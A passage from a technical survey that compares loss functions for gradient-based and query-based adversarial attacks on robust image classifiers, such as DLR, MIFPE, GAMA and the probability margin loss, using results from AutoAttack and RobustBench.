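| PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

This version of PGD most often achieved the lowest accuracy. Replacing it with APGD reduced the average accuracy by one or two points, while replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses reduced it by four to six.

A few networks strongly affect these averages. The next table shows APGD's results on five CIFAR-10 networks, rounded to whole percentages. One network comes from Atzmon and colleagues, one from Mądry and colleagues, and the other three from defences by Pang and colleagues, Wang and Zhang, and Zhang and Xu.

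| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, no adversarial training | 86% | 0% | 0% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79% | 40% | 45% |
| Wang and Zhang | 68% | 64% | 37% |
| Zhang and Xu | 69% | 64% | 49% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 45% | 46% | 46% |

Cross-entropy failed completely on the first network, which has no robustness. Together with the network from Atzmon and colleagues and one MNIST network, that network accounts for about three quarters of the average difference between cross-entropy and the margin loss. On the network from Mądry and colleagues, which is more typical of adversarial training, cross-entropy was the strongest of the three.

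DLR's advantage over the margin loss is even more concentrated and comes entirely from three networks, two by Wang and Zhang and one by Zhang and Xu. On the other 40 networks, the margin loss produced slightly lower accuracy on average than DLR.

Scale is unlikely to explain the three exceptions, because multiplying the logits by a constant does not change sign steps on the margin loss. Ordinary PGD also worked best on these networks with its largest step size, 2ε, which did badly on most other networks. Croce and Hein suspected that such defences distort the loss so much that large, nearly random steps work better than careful ones.

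They preferred DLR because its failures were less severe. When each loss used its best attack, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single network and never more than 5 points better. This is a good reason to use DLR in an automatic test, where nobody checks each network for unusual behaviour. Under an L2 limit, the losses differed only slightly.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines APGD with two existing attacks and leaves the user no settings to tune. An image counts as misclassified if any part succeeds.

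| Part | What it optimises | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | Cross-entropy with the correct label | One run of 100 steps |
| APGD | Targeted DLR | 100 steps for each of nine labels |
| FAB | The smallest change that reaches a target label | 100 steps for each of nine labels |
| Square Attack | The classifier's scores, by random search | One run of 5,000 queries |

Like DeepFool, FAB approximates the boundary between the correct label and the target as flat and searches for the nearest point on it. Square Attack uses no gradients.

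The nine target labels are the incorrect ones with the highest scores on the original image. CIFAR-10 has only nine incorrect labels for each image, so this part of AutoAttack targets all of them, as MultiTargeted does, but with a different loss and optimiser. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it leaves out most labels.

On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeted DLR found more errors than untargeted DLR on 35 of 36 networks. The largest gain was on a network by Kim and Wang, where accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. The comparison somewhat favours targeting, since the targeted attack had nine runs and the untargeted one had five. On most of the MNIST networks, untargeted DLR was stronger.

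Targeted DLR was also the most reliable part. Croce and Hein measured how far each part fell short of the best single attack on the same network. The largest shortfall was less than 12 points for targeted DLR, 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for cross-entropy.

Targeted DLR fell furthest short on a defence by Xiao and colleagues that makes the classifier's output discontinuous. It left an accuracy of 32.34%, while Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced accuracy to 20.44%. A longer Square Attack reduced it to 8.0% on 500 images. A loss that ignores scale therefore avoids only one kind of gradient masking, and defences still need to be tested with a gradient-free attack.

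Cross-entropy remains useful for attacking randomised defences, whose output can change each time they process the same image. An image just beyond the decision boundary may be misclassified once and correctly classified the next time. Raising cross-entropy keeps reducing confidence in the correct label after the first error, which makes the error more likely to recur. APGD with cross-entropy was stronger than APGD with untargeted DLR in each of nine tests of randomised defences. On one network, it reduced accuracy to 7.19%, while APGD with DLR reduced it to 12.63%.

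The four attacks also find different errors. On one of Wang and Zhang's networks, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 31.19%, while all four together reduced it to 29.35%.

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to standardise the evaluations on its leaderboard. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, call AutoAttack the de facto standard for benchmarking robustness. But developers can design defences that happen to resist a fixed test. Croce and colleagues therefore invite outside researchers to submit results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. They especially want such attacks when AutoAttack issues a warning that its estimate of robust accuracy may be too high. They aim to list the RobustBench models by the best available estimate of their robust accuracy, whichever attack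 produced it.

### Jitter

Logits can also be too small for cross-entropy. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) studied 19 CIFAR-10 networks in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* and found two whose logits were all close to zero and whose highest confidence never reached 0.51. They suggested that on such networks the loss changes too little between steps to guide the attack.

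Their loss, Jitter, first divides the logits by the largest absolute logit and multiplies them by 10. It then applies the softmax:

q = softmax(10 · z / max |z_i|)

For the cat photograph, this turns the logits 4, 3, 1 and 0 into 10, 7.5, 2.5 and 0, and gives cat a rescaled confidence of 0.924. Multiplying the original logits by 20 doesn't change that confidence, but adding 10 to each of them would reduce it to about 0.60. Jitter is therefore affected by shifts but not by scale, while DLR is affected by neither.

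The attack then maximises the distance between these confidences and the correct answer:

L_Jitter = |q + noise − Y|

Y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, and the bars denote Euclidean length. The attack draws new Gaussian noise for each label at every step. This randomly changes the labels' weights and makes the attack less likely to keep moving toward the same misclassification.

Schwinn and colleagues added the noise because ordinary attacks tended to produce the same few mistakes, such as confusing cats with dogs or cars with trucks. On a network by Ding and colleagues, APGD with untargeted DLR caused no errors on pictures of cars or trucks. Jitter caused a much wider range of errors.

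They tested the components separately on one of the networks with very small logits, by Jin and Rinard.

| Loss used with APGD | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.34% |
| Cross-entropy after rescaling | 18.29% |
| Euclidean distance after rescaling | 18.13% |
| Euclidean distance after rescaling, with noise | 7.54% |

Rescaling and noise both helped considerably on this network. Replacing cross-entropy with Euclidean distance had little effect by itself, but the noise improved attacks only with Euclidean distance.

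With 100 steps of APGD, Jitter found more errors than cross-entropy, the margin loss or untargeted DLR on all 19 networks. Its lead over the second-best loss was 13.8 points on Jin and Rinard's network but less than one point on most of the others. Schwinn and colleagues chose the amount of noise separately for each network by trying five values on 100 images. The other losses had no such tuning, which gave Jitter a small advantage in the comparison.

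Once an image is misclassified, Jitter also divides the loss by the size of the perturbation and keeps only changes that preserve the error. This brings the adversarial images closer to the originals but does not affect robust accuracy. The average L2 size of Jitter's perturbations was 0.19, compared with 0.52 for cross-entropy.

### Rescaling the logits before cross-entropy

Yu and Xu kept cross-entropy and changed only its input. Their loss is called MIFPE, for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors":

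L_MIFPE = cross-entropy of (T · z / Δ) with the correct label

Δ is the gap between the two highest logits, and T is a constant set to about 1. The attack recomputes Δ at every step, so the rescaled gap between the top two labels is always T. It treats Δ as a fixed number when it computes the gradient.

The cat photograph already has a gap of 1, so MIFPE leaves its logits unchanged when T is 1. If the logits are 80, 60, 20 and 0, MIFPE divides them by 20 to get 4, 3, 1 and 0, so the weights are the same. Unlike DLR and the margin loss, MIFPE uses all the logits and pushes up the logit of every incorrect label.

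Yu and Xu tested MIFPE with 100 steps of PGD, using momentum and a step size that falls steadily to zero. It gave lower accuracy than cross-entropy, the margin loss and untargeted DLR in all 40 comparisons. The table shows four of the CIFAR-10 networks, each with the best result then known from longer evaluations.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | MIFPE | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
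| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |

A single untargeted run of MIFPE came close to the best known figures on these networks. It did less well on MNIST, where it left a network trained with fast adversarial training with an accuracy of 86.57%, compared with the best known figure of 82.93%.

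Tests on the TRADES network suggest that the loss mattered more than the details of the optimiser. With plain PGD, accuracy was 55.46% under cross-entropy and 53.42% under MIFPE. Adding momentum and the falling step size reduced each figure by only 0.2 to 0.25 percentage points.

Schwinn and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison between MIFPE and Jitter. On the network from fast adversarial training, cross-entropy gave almost the same accuracy in both papers, 45.83% and 45.75%, so the two optimisers seem about equally strong there. Jitter lowered accuracy to 44.49% and MIFPE to 43.57%, both with 100 steps.

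### Rounding error, or a better choice of labels

Yu and Xu attribute MIFPE's success to smaller floating-point errors. Their explanation is convincing for the network from Atzmon and colleagues, where cross-entropy had no gradient, but the plain margin loss fixed that problem too, and its result was within one image of MIFPE's. MIFPE's largest improvements over the margin loss were on networks with much smaller logits. Yu and Xu argue that rounding still distorts the gradient on these networks, especially near the decision boundary, where cross-entropy attacks often stalled.

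Their experiments make this explanation doubtful. They ran the attack in half, single and double precision, with the rescaled gap fixed at various values. Accuracy followed a similar pattern in all three, except that higher precision allowed larger gaps before the attack failed. Ordinary PGD hardly improved with higher precision. Double precision makes relative rounding errors about 500 million times smaller than single precision does, so if rounding were the main obstacle on these networks, the extra precision should have removed most of it.

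Rescaling also changes how cross-entropy divides its upward push among the incorrect labels, and would do so even in exact arithmetic. The table shows each label's share for the cat photograph.

| Logits multiplied by | dog | fox | truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| 1 | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

When the logits are very small, cross-entropy gives all the incorrect labels almost equal weight, even if the pixel changes that raise one lower the others. This could explain why rescaling was so effective on Jin and Rinard's network. When the logits are large, cross-entropy behaves like the margin loss and gives weight to only one incorrect label, the runner-up. MIFPE keeps the scale between these extremes, so the runner-up gets the most weight but the other labels still contribute.

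Another of Yu and Xu's experiments fits this account. They enlarged the logits until only a chosen number had non-zero weights, and found that the attack was stronger when more logits had non-zero weights. The scale of the logits changed along with the number of labels, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of that number. Still, it suggests that leaving labels out of a loss can matter as much as numerical accuracy.

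### Recomputing the scale at every step

Yu and Xu had chosen T = 1 by experiment. In 2025, Yu and colleagues derived a value from the size of the floating-point error, and called the resulting loss T-MIFPE. They assumed that the absolute error in the gradient has a fixed upper limit, so the relative error is smallest when the useful part of the gradient is largest. While an untargeted attack has not yet succeeded, this means maximising

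g(t) = (t / Δ) · (1 − p_y)

where p_y is the correct label's confidence after multiplying the logits by t/Δ. If t is small, the first factor is small. If t is large, p_y approaches 1 and the second factor vanishes. The best value, t*, lies in between and satisfies

t* = Δ · B(B − 1) / (−S)

B is the sum of exp(t*(z_i − z_(1))/Δ) over all labels, and S is the same sum with each term multiplied by z_i − z_(1). Both B and S depend on t*, so the equation doesn't give t* directly and has to be solved. The paper describes part of the derivation as linear in t, which ignores this dependence, but the condition for the maximum is correct.

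For the cat photograph, t* is about 1.07, which gives g = 0.3042. The fixed setting, t = 1, gives 0.3036, which is nearly as good.

Yu and colleagues also analysed untargeted attacks after they succeed, and targeted attacks before and after success. For an untargeted attack that has succeeded, they recommend the largest scale that does not round the correct label's exponential to zero. This may produce a more accurate gradient, but it cannot affect robust accuracy. They tested only untargeted attacks, so their recommendations for targeted attacks have no experimental support yet.

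T-MIFPE improved only slightly on MIFPE. With 100 steps of PGD, accuracy was usually less than 0.1 points lower with T-MIFPE than with MIFPE, and T-MIFPE was the slightly weaker attack on both ImageNet networks. On one of these, accuracy was 25.72% with T-MIFPE and 25.64% with MIFPE. Yu and colleagues used a single random seed throughout, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Even with the optimised scale, T-MIFPE reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained with Ding and colleagues' method only to 47.05%, while AutoAttack reduced it to 39.76%. The choice of label probably accounts for much of the difference. On a smaller network trained with the same method, Croce and Hein had reduced accuracy from 50.26% to 41.74% by replacing untargeted DLR with runs targeting each of the nine incorrect labels.

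## 2020 to 2026: combining and switching losses within one attack

Attacking each incorrect label in turn exposed many errors in Ding and colleagues' networks that a single untargeted run missed, but the extra runs require much more computation. Since 2020, researchers have tried to find the same errors in one or a few runs by combining several losses or changing the loss partway through.

### When half of the margin takes over

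The gradient of the margin loss has two terms. For the cat photograph, one raises the dog logit and the other lowers the cat logit. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) found that one term can outweigh the other and push the attack in the wrong direction.

They illustrate this with a single number as the input. In the similar example below, the attacker starts at 0 and may move anywhere between −2 and 2. Both logits follow straight lines between the positions shown.

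| Position | cat logit | dog logit | Margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 4.6 | 5 | 0.4 |
| −0.2 | 4.6 | 3.2 | −1.4 |
| 0 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 0.2 | 3.4 | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 1 | −2.4 |

Near 0, moving right lowers the cat logit three times as fast as it lowers the dog logit. This raises the margin loss, so PGD moves right and gets stuck at 0.2, where the classifier is still correct. An attack that maximized only the dog logit would keep moving left and cause an error once it passed −1.6.

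Restarts would solve this small example, because PGD also succeeds from any starting point to the left of −0.2. They helped much less on a CIFAR-10 network that Zhang and Xu trained with adversarial interpolation. Its accuracy was about 72% under ordinary PGD and about 71% after 100 restarts of 400 steps each, while AutoAttack reduced it to 36.46%.

Croce and Hein had found DLR much stronger than the margin loss on three networks, including this one. The scale of the logits could not explain the difference, but imbalanced gradients are a plausible reason. On this network and three others, Ma and colleagues found more errors by raising only the highest incorrect logit than by raising the full margin.

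Ma and colleagues identify label smoothing as one reason PGD can overestimate robustness. This training method replaces the single correct label with a mixture that gives some weight to every other class. It encourages the network to give all the incorrect labels similar logits, which shrinks the gradients of those logits. When they added label smoothing to standard adversarial training, accuracy under PGD rose from 45.32% to 51.15%, but accuracy under their own attack fell slightly, from 44.70% to 44.54%. The gain under PGD therefore did not reflect greater robustness.

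### Margin decomposition

The margin decomposition attack optimises one term of the margin before it optimises both. The standard version uses 100 steps.

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. For the first 20 steps, either raise the highest incorrect logit or lower the correct logit. The choice alternates from one restart to the next.
3. For the other 80 steps, raise the full margin loss.

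The step size starts at 2ε in each stage and falls smoothly towards zero. A second version runs the same procedure separately for each incorrect label. The table gives accuracies for five of the 17 CIFAR-10 networks that Ma and colleagues tested.

| Training method | PGD | DLR | Margin decomposition | Margin decomposition for each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation (Zhang and Xu) | 73.05% | 52.87% | 45.07% | 37.54% |
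| Sensible adversarial training (Kim and Wang) | 60.61% | 50.54% | 39.91% | 34.87% |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 61.20% | 46.36% | 39.39% | 37.03% |
| TRADES | 54.98% | 53.66% | 52.74% | 52.51% |
| Standard adversarial training | 45.32% | 51.22% | 44.70% | 44.49% |

Untargeted margin decomposition beat the other untargeted attacks on all 17 networks, by 0.54 to 6.41 points. On ten networks it came within one point of the version that targets each label in a separate run. On the other seven it fell short by 2.0 to 7.5 points, so a better sequence of losses did not fully replace the extra runs.

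The large steps may explain some of the improvement. PGD used steps of 0.8/255 in this comparison, but Croce and Hein had already found that it worked best on such networks with steps of 2ε, which are 20 times as large. When Ma and colleagues reversed the order of their two stages on Zhang and Xu's network, accuracy was 47.08%, compared with 45.07% in the normal order. The order therefore accounts for two points, but most of the fall from 73.05% must come from something both versions share, either the separate terms or the step sizes.

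Running a separate attack for each label can also fail on such networks. Zhang and Xu's network kept an accuracy of 66.30% under Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted loss, also with steps of 0.8/255, but 37.53% under targeted DLR, which APGD optimises with large early steps.

### GAMA's guided margin

Another way to choose a direction is to see how the network responds to the first few steps. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, do this with their Guided Adversarial Margin Attack, or GAMA. It raises

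L = max over i ≠ y of p_i − p_y + λ · |p − p_start|²

Here p is the list of confidences at the current image, p_start is the list at the starting image, and the bars denote Euclidean length. The first part is a margin between confidences instead of logits. The second part, the guidance, increases as the confidences move away from their starting values. Its weight λ begins at 50 and falls steadily to 0 over the first 25 of 100 steps, so the remaining steps use only the margin.

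The derivative of the guidance with respect to each confidence is 2λ times the change in that confidence so far. Suppose the first steps on the cat photograph change the confidences for cat, dog, fox and truck from 0.696, 0.256, 0.035 and 0.013 to 0.60, 0.26, 0.13 and 0.01. Dog is still the runner-up, so the margin gives dog's confidence a weight of +1 and fox's 0. With λ near 50, the guidance adds about −9.6 to cat's weight, 0.4 to dog's, 9.5 to fox's and −0.3 to truck's. The attack now pushes mainly toward fox, the label whose confidence has risen most.

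Sriramanan and colleagues tested the components separately on a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, using a single run of each attack.

| Loss | 100 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 55.61% | 56.70% |
| Margin between logits | 54.19% | 55.04% |
| Margin between confidences | 53.94% | 54.87% |
| Margin between confidences, with guidance | 53.73% | 54.96% |
| Complete GAMA attack with PGD | 53.29% | 54.95% |

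The complete attack also uses a different random start, which moves every pixel value up or down by the full ε. Guidance helped with 100 steps but not with ten, probably because it takes up too much of a ten-step search. For short attacks, Sriramanan and colleagues replaced PGD with the Frank-Wolfe method, which moves the image part of the way towards a corner of the allowed set at each step. This reduced the ten-step accuracy to 54.27%.

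On ten CIFAR-10 networks, one GAMA run came within 0.4 points of a MultiTargeted attack that used five times as many steps to target the five highest-ranked incorrect labels. GAMA was slightly stronger on two of the networks. Combining GAMA with those five labels reduced accuracy by another 0.20 to 0.65 points, so the single run had missed some errors.

### Alternating objectives

*Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos, 2022) applied the idea of changing the loss more generally, by alternating between existing losses during a PGD run. The attack was stronger than single-loss PGD across 25 defences on three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it also beat APGD, FAB, GAMA and margin decomposition.

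Alternating between losses worked better than adding them in fixed proportions. With a fixed sum, the search stops at any point where the gradients of the parts cancel. An attack that alternates can often still increase one loss after reaching a maximum of another. Antoniou and colleagues suggest that alternating therefore explores a wider range of perturbations. They interpret GAMA and margin decomposition the same way, since both attacks change their objective partway through.

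### The Minimal Difference loss

In a targeted attack, the loss can also make unwanted switches between labels. The Carlini-Wagner loss compares the target with whichever other label has the highest logit, and lowering that logit can let another label overtake it. In *Constrained Gradient Descent*, Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022) show an attack that aimed to make a network classify a CIFAR-10 image as class 7. Classes 8 and 9 alternately had the highest logit, and the attack failed. On one of Ding and colleagues' networks, for 226 of 512 images, the prediction switched to the same class at least ten times under at least one budget.

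They proposed the Minimal Difference loss, which compares the target with every label ahead of it:

L = sum over i of max(z_i + δ − z_t, 0)

The attacker lowers this loss. The number δ is 10^−15 and only handles ties. For the cat photograph with fox as the target, the losses affect the logits as follows.

| Attack towards fox | cat | dog | fox | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
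| Minimal Difference | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy with fox | −0.696 | −0.256 | 0.965 | −0.013 |

Minimal Difference lowers the scores of cat and dog together, but does not act on truck because truck's score is already below fox's. Once fox has the highest score, the gradient is zero, so the attack gains nothing from increasing fox's lead.

This cut-off makes little difference in ordinary PGD, where the search can stop as soon as the attack succeeds. The improvement in PGD must come from pushing down all the leading labels at once. The cut-off is more useful in Lin and colleagues' other attack, Constrained Gradient Descent, which lets pixels temporarily exceed the perturbation budget and adds a penalty for this. When the target label has the highest score, only the penalty remains in the loss, and it moves the image back towards the allowed set.

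On seven CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation budget of 16/255, APGD found 0.6% to 4.5% more adversarial examples with the Minimal Difference loss than with the best of cross-entropy, DLR and Carlini-Wagner. Constrained Gradient Descent found even more and took 11% to 19% less time than APGD.

These gains are for targeted attacks. For untargeted attacks, Lin and colleagues used the ordinary margin with a cut-off at zero instead.

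Their results also show why evaluators combine losses. Out of 10,000 images tested on Ding and colleagues' network, Constrained Gradient Descent succeeded on 308 that APGD with cross-entropy missed. APGD with cross-entropy was weaker overall but succeeded on 164 that Constrained Gradient Descent missed.

### The probability margin loss

The ordinary margin loss is already a combination of two cross-entropy losses. If m is the runner-up,

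log p_m − log p_y = z_m − z_y

because both confidences have the same denominator, which cancels. Raising the margin therefore means raising cross-entropy with the correct label and lowering cross-entropy with the runner-up, in equal measure.

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, leave out the logarithms. Their probability margin loss is

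L_PM = p_m − p_y

The gradient of a confidence is the confidence multiplied by the gradient of its logarithm, so

∇L_PM = p_y ∇(−log p_y) + p_m ∇(log p_m)

This is the same pair of cross-entropy gradients, now weighted by the two confidences. For the cat photograph, the weights are 0.696 for the first gradient and 0.256 for the second.

| What the attack does | cat | dog | fox | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
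| Raise cross-entropy with cat | −0.304 | 0.256 | 0.035 | 0.013 |
| Lower cross-entropy with dog | −0.696 | 0.744 | −0.035 | −0.013 |
| Raise the logit margin (sum of the rows above) | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise the probability margin (weighted sum) | −0.390 | 0.369 | 0.015 | 0.006 |

Dog receives 95% of the upward push under the probability margin, and fox and truck share the other 5%. Dog's share is 84% under cross-entropy with cat and 100% under the logit margin.

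In the gradient, any label i other than the top two has weight p_i(p_y − p_m), which is positive while the classifier is right and reaches zero at the decision boundary. There, the top two labels have equal and opposite weights, so the gradient points in the same direction as the logit margin's. The loss thus starts as a compromise between cross-entropy and the margin, and becomes more like the margin as the runner-up's probability approaches that of the true label.

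The loss that Xie and colleagues present as new is the same margin between confidences that GAMA uses. Carlini and Wagner's f2 was a targeted version, and it did badly because its gradients were tiny compared with those of the distance penalty. PGD has no such penalty, and the adversarially trained networks in later tests usually gave less extreme confidences.

### Results on 29 networks

Xie and colleagues tested 29 networks from the top of RobustBench's leaderboards: ten for CIFAR-10, eight for CIFAR-100 and eleven for ImageNet. With both PGD and APGD, the probability margin gave lower accuracy than cross-entropy, DLR and the logit margin on every network. Accuracy was 0.03 to 1.56 points lower than with the best of those three losses, and the average difference with APGD on ImageNet was 1.22 points.

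The logit margin uses only two of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, which may explain why the lead was largest on that dataset. Cross-entropy uses all of them, but an attack that maximizes it keeps raising the scores of the other 998 even when the highest-scoring wrong label is about to overtake the correct one.

Under PGD, alternating objectives and MIFPE each lowered accuracy more than the plain probability margin did on 28 of the 29 networks. The exception was an ImageNet network that mixes the outputs of two classifiers, where accuracy was 62.53% under MIFPE and 59.20% under the probability margin.

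Xie and colleagues got their best results by combining the loss with margin decomposition. Their Probability Margin Attack (PMA) uses one of the two confidences for 25 steps and the difference between them for 75. It was the strongest single attack on all 29 networks, but it never led the next best by more than about 0.2 points.

With only one restart, PMA as printed begins with 25 steps that lower p_y. The gradient of −p_y is p_y times the gradient of cross-entropy with the correct label, and a sign step ignores that positive factor, so these steps are equivalent to sign steps on cross-entropy. The attack then switches to a loss whose sign shows whether the classifier is wrong.

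PMA came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every network. It was slightly stronger on two CIFAR-10 networks and tied on a third, although the paper reports three wins. In a speed test with an ImageNet network and 10,000 images, PMA took 718 seconds and AutoAttack took 22,328 seconds, about 31 times as long. Xie and colleagues also added targeted APGD to PMA, and its separate runs for each label found errors that PMA had missed. The combination beat AutoAttack on all 29 networks, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, in about a quarter of the time.

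The attack needed less computation, which made it practical to test a million images from the web. These images have no ImageNet labels, so Xie and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it changed the network's original prediction. For each of five networks, the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack fell from over 59% on ImageNet's test images to under 19% on the web images. Many of the web images may show things outside ImageNet's classes, and predictions for those may be easy to change. The drop could therefore reflect the choice of images as much as a weakness that the smaller test missed.

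### Overconfident networks

The probability margin stops working on overconfident networks for the same reason as cross-entropy. As the logits grow, the correct label's weight rounds to zero, followed by the weights of all the other labels. The first stage of PMA does not help, because its gradient vanishes when cross-entropy's does. GAMA has the same weakness, because its margin and guidance both depend on confidences.

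Xie and colleagues' 29 networks are a poor test of this problem because cross-entropy worked reasonably well on all of them. The networks' accuracy under attack with cross-entropy was never more than 8.4 points higher than with the probability margin. Cross-entropy had failed almost completely on the network from Atzmon and colleagues.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by rescaling the logits before computing the confidences, as MIFPE does. Comparing the result with that of an attack on the logit margin is also useful.

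### Several losses at once

A single image is unlikely to maximise several different losses. *MOS-Attack* (Guo, Gong and colleagues, 2025) therefore optimises a small set of perturbed images together, aiming for every loss to be high on at least one of them. Different images can then be optimised for different losses, rather than all for the same compromise.

For each loss, only the best image in the set matters, and which image is best can change abruptly. Guo and colleagues use a smooth approximation that also gives some weight to the other images. A common one replaces the maximum of a and b with log(exp(a) + exp(b)). If two images have losses of 2 and 1, their gradients get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. One version of the attack uses eight losses and another uses three selected ones. Each image in the set needs its own gradient computations, so the amount of computation grows much as it does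 with restarts.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) automates the choice of loss as part of a search for the best attack on a particular defence. The options include targeted losses, untargeted losses and the difference between the two, computed from either logits or confidences.

*Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search* (2021) searches for the formula of the loss. The best formulas frequently used exponentials, maxima and the softmax, which also appear in the probability margin. The researchers simplified five of these formulas and tested them on seven adversarially trained networks that were not used in the search. Only three of 210 accuracies were worse than those from hand-designed losses, and the best new losses improved on the best existing ones by 0.8% to 2.4%. Losses found with ten steps of PGD also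 worked with 100 steps and with APGD, so an evaluator can reuse them without repeating the search.

### A cross-entropy start for APGD

A much simpler combination came close to targeted APGD. Variant A, from Al-Najjar and Jelasity's *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026), starts APGD with cross-entropy and then switches to DLR. The switch comes very early, after an initialisation phase that computes a gradient before the main loop. On an ordinary network, cross-entropy therefore seems to determine only the direction of the first step.

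Variant A+ adds a few more steps before the main DLR search. Each of these steps finds the label with the tenth-highest confidence, which on CIFAR-10 is the least likely one, and minimises the targeted DLR loss for that label. The extra steps end when these labels change little from one step to the next.

The formula pushes the image away from the tenth label, as Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe, but it also changes other logits. Suppose the cat photograph had six more labels, the lowest with a logit of −2. The weights would be −0.20 for cat, 0 for dog, 0.24 each for fox and truck, and −0.29 for the lowest label. The extra steps raise the logits of the third and fourth labels, which gives them a chance to overtake the runner-up before DLR concentrates on one label.

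The table shows the results on a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 92.44%.

| Attack | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 seconds |
| Variant B: DLR, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 seconds |
| APGD with DLR | 68.23% | 276 seconds |
| Variant A: cross-entropy, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 seconds |
| Variant A+ | 67.44% | 275 seconds |
| Targeted APGD | 67.29% | 1,938 seconds |

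A+ took about one seventh as long as targeted APGD, and the network's accuracy under A+ was only 0.15 points higher, or 15 images out of 10,000. The gap was less than 0.2 points on 11 of the paper's 12 networks and 0.70 points on the other, which was trained to read house numbers. A+ saved less time on four of the networks because the untargeted attacks used five restarts there.

Xie and colleagues had tested the same CIFAR-10 network, and the two papers' results for APGD with cross-entropy and with DLR agree to within 0.1 points. The newer methods can therefore be roughly compared, at 100 steps each. Accuracy was 67.51% under MIFPE, 67.46% under alternating objectives, 67.42% under margin decomposition and 67.33% under PMA. All are within 0.2 points of the accuracy under A+, so on this network combining or rescaling the losses matters more than the choice of method.

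Neither set of networks includes those on which Ma and colleagues found strongly imbalanced gradients. On Zhang and Xu's network, Ma and colleagues' best untargeted attack missed errors on 7.5% of the images that separate runs for each label found. A small gap on typical networks is therefore weak evidence that one run will be enough for a defence with an unusual training method.

Variant B, which reverses the order, was weaker than APGD with DLR on all eight networks where Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested it. They conclude that cross-entropy is better for starting the search and DLR for the main part. However, Variant B was stronger than cross-entropy alone on all eight, so starting with the other loss helped whichever loss was used for the main part. B does worse than A mainly because it uses cross-entropy, the weaker loss, for nearly all the steps. Cross-entropy can settle at a point where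 several incorrect labels are close behind the correct one, while DLR keeps pushing one of them past it.

Their experiment doesn't establish why such a brief start has such a large effect. The first gradient may point towards a better label. The effect may also come from how APGD records its best loss. Cross-entropy is always positive, while DLR is negative until the classifier makes an error. If Variant A keeps the initial cross-entropy value as its record, DLR could rarely exceed it before the attack succeeds. APGD would then return to the starting image each time it reduced the step size, and a single run would behave more like several restarts.

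## Since 2019: losses for attacks without the model's gradients

The attacks described so far compute gradients through the classifier, but many attackers can only see its outputs. A query attack submits altered images to the classifier and uses the scores it returns. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the adversarial image on a different network, the source model, and hopes that it also fools the target network, the victim model. These attacks mostly use the same losses, but the losses' relative effectiveness changes, especially when the attacker wants a particular label.

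### Random search

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes the random search that AutoAttack uses as its gradient-free part. Under an L-infinity limit, the search works as follows.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, and move each colour in each stripe up or down by ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour, move all the values in the square to either ε above or ε below their originals.
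3. Submit the image to the model. Keep the change if the loss improves, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat, with smaller squares as the search goes on, until the attack succeeds or runs out of queries.

The search uses the loss only to decide which of two images is better. The size of the improvement doesn't matter, so multiplying the logits by 20 has no effect on a search with the margin loss. A confidence and its logarithm also lead to the same decisions, unless rounding makes two different values equal. The choice of loss matters only because different losses can rank the same two images differently.

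Andriushchenko and colleagues used the margin loss for untargeted attacks. With ε = 0.05, their attack fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet images tested, with an average of 73 queries and a median of 11.

### Why the targeted version uses cross-entropy

A targeted attack could minimise the corresponding margin, the highest logit among the other labels minus the target's logit. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that attacks with this loss used queries inefficiently, particularly on ImageNet. They hypothesise that the strongest competing label keeps changing, so successive changes to the image tend to cancel each other out. They switched to the target label's cross-entropy, which depends on every label's logit.

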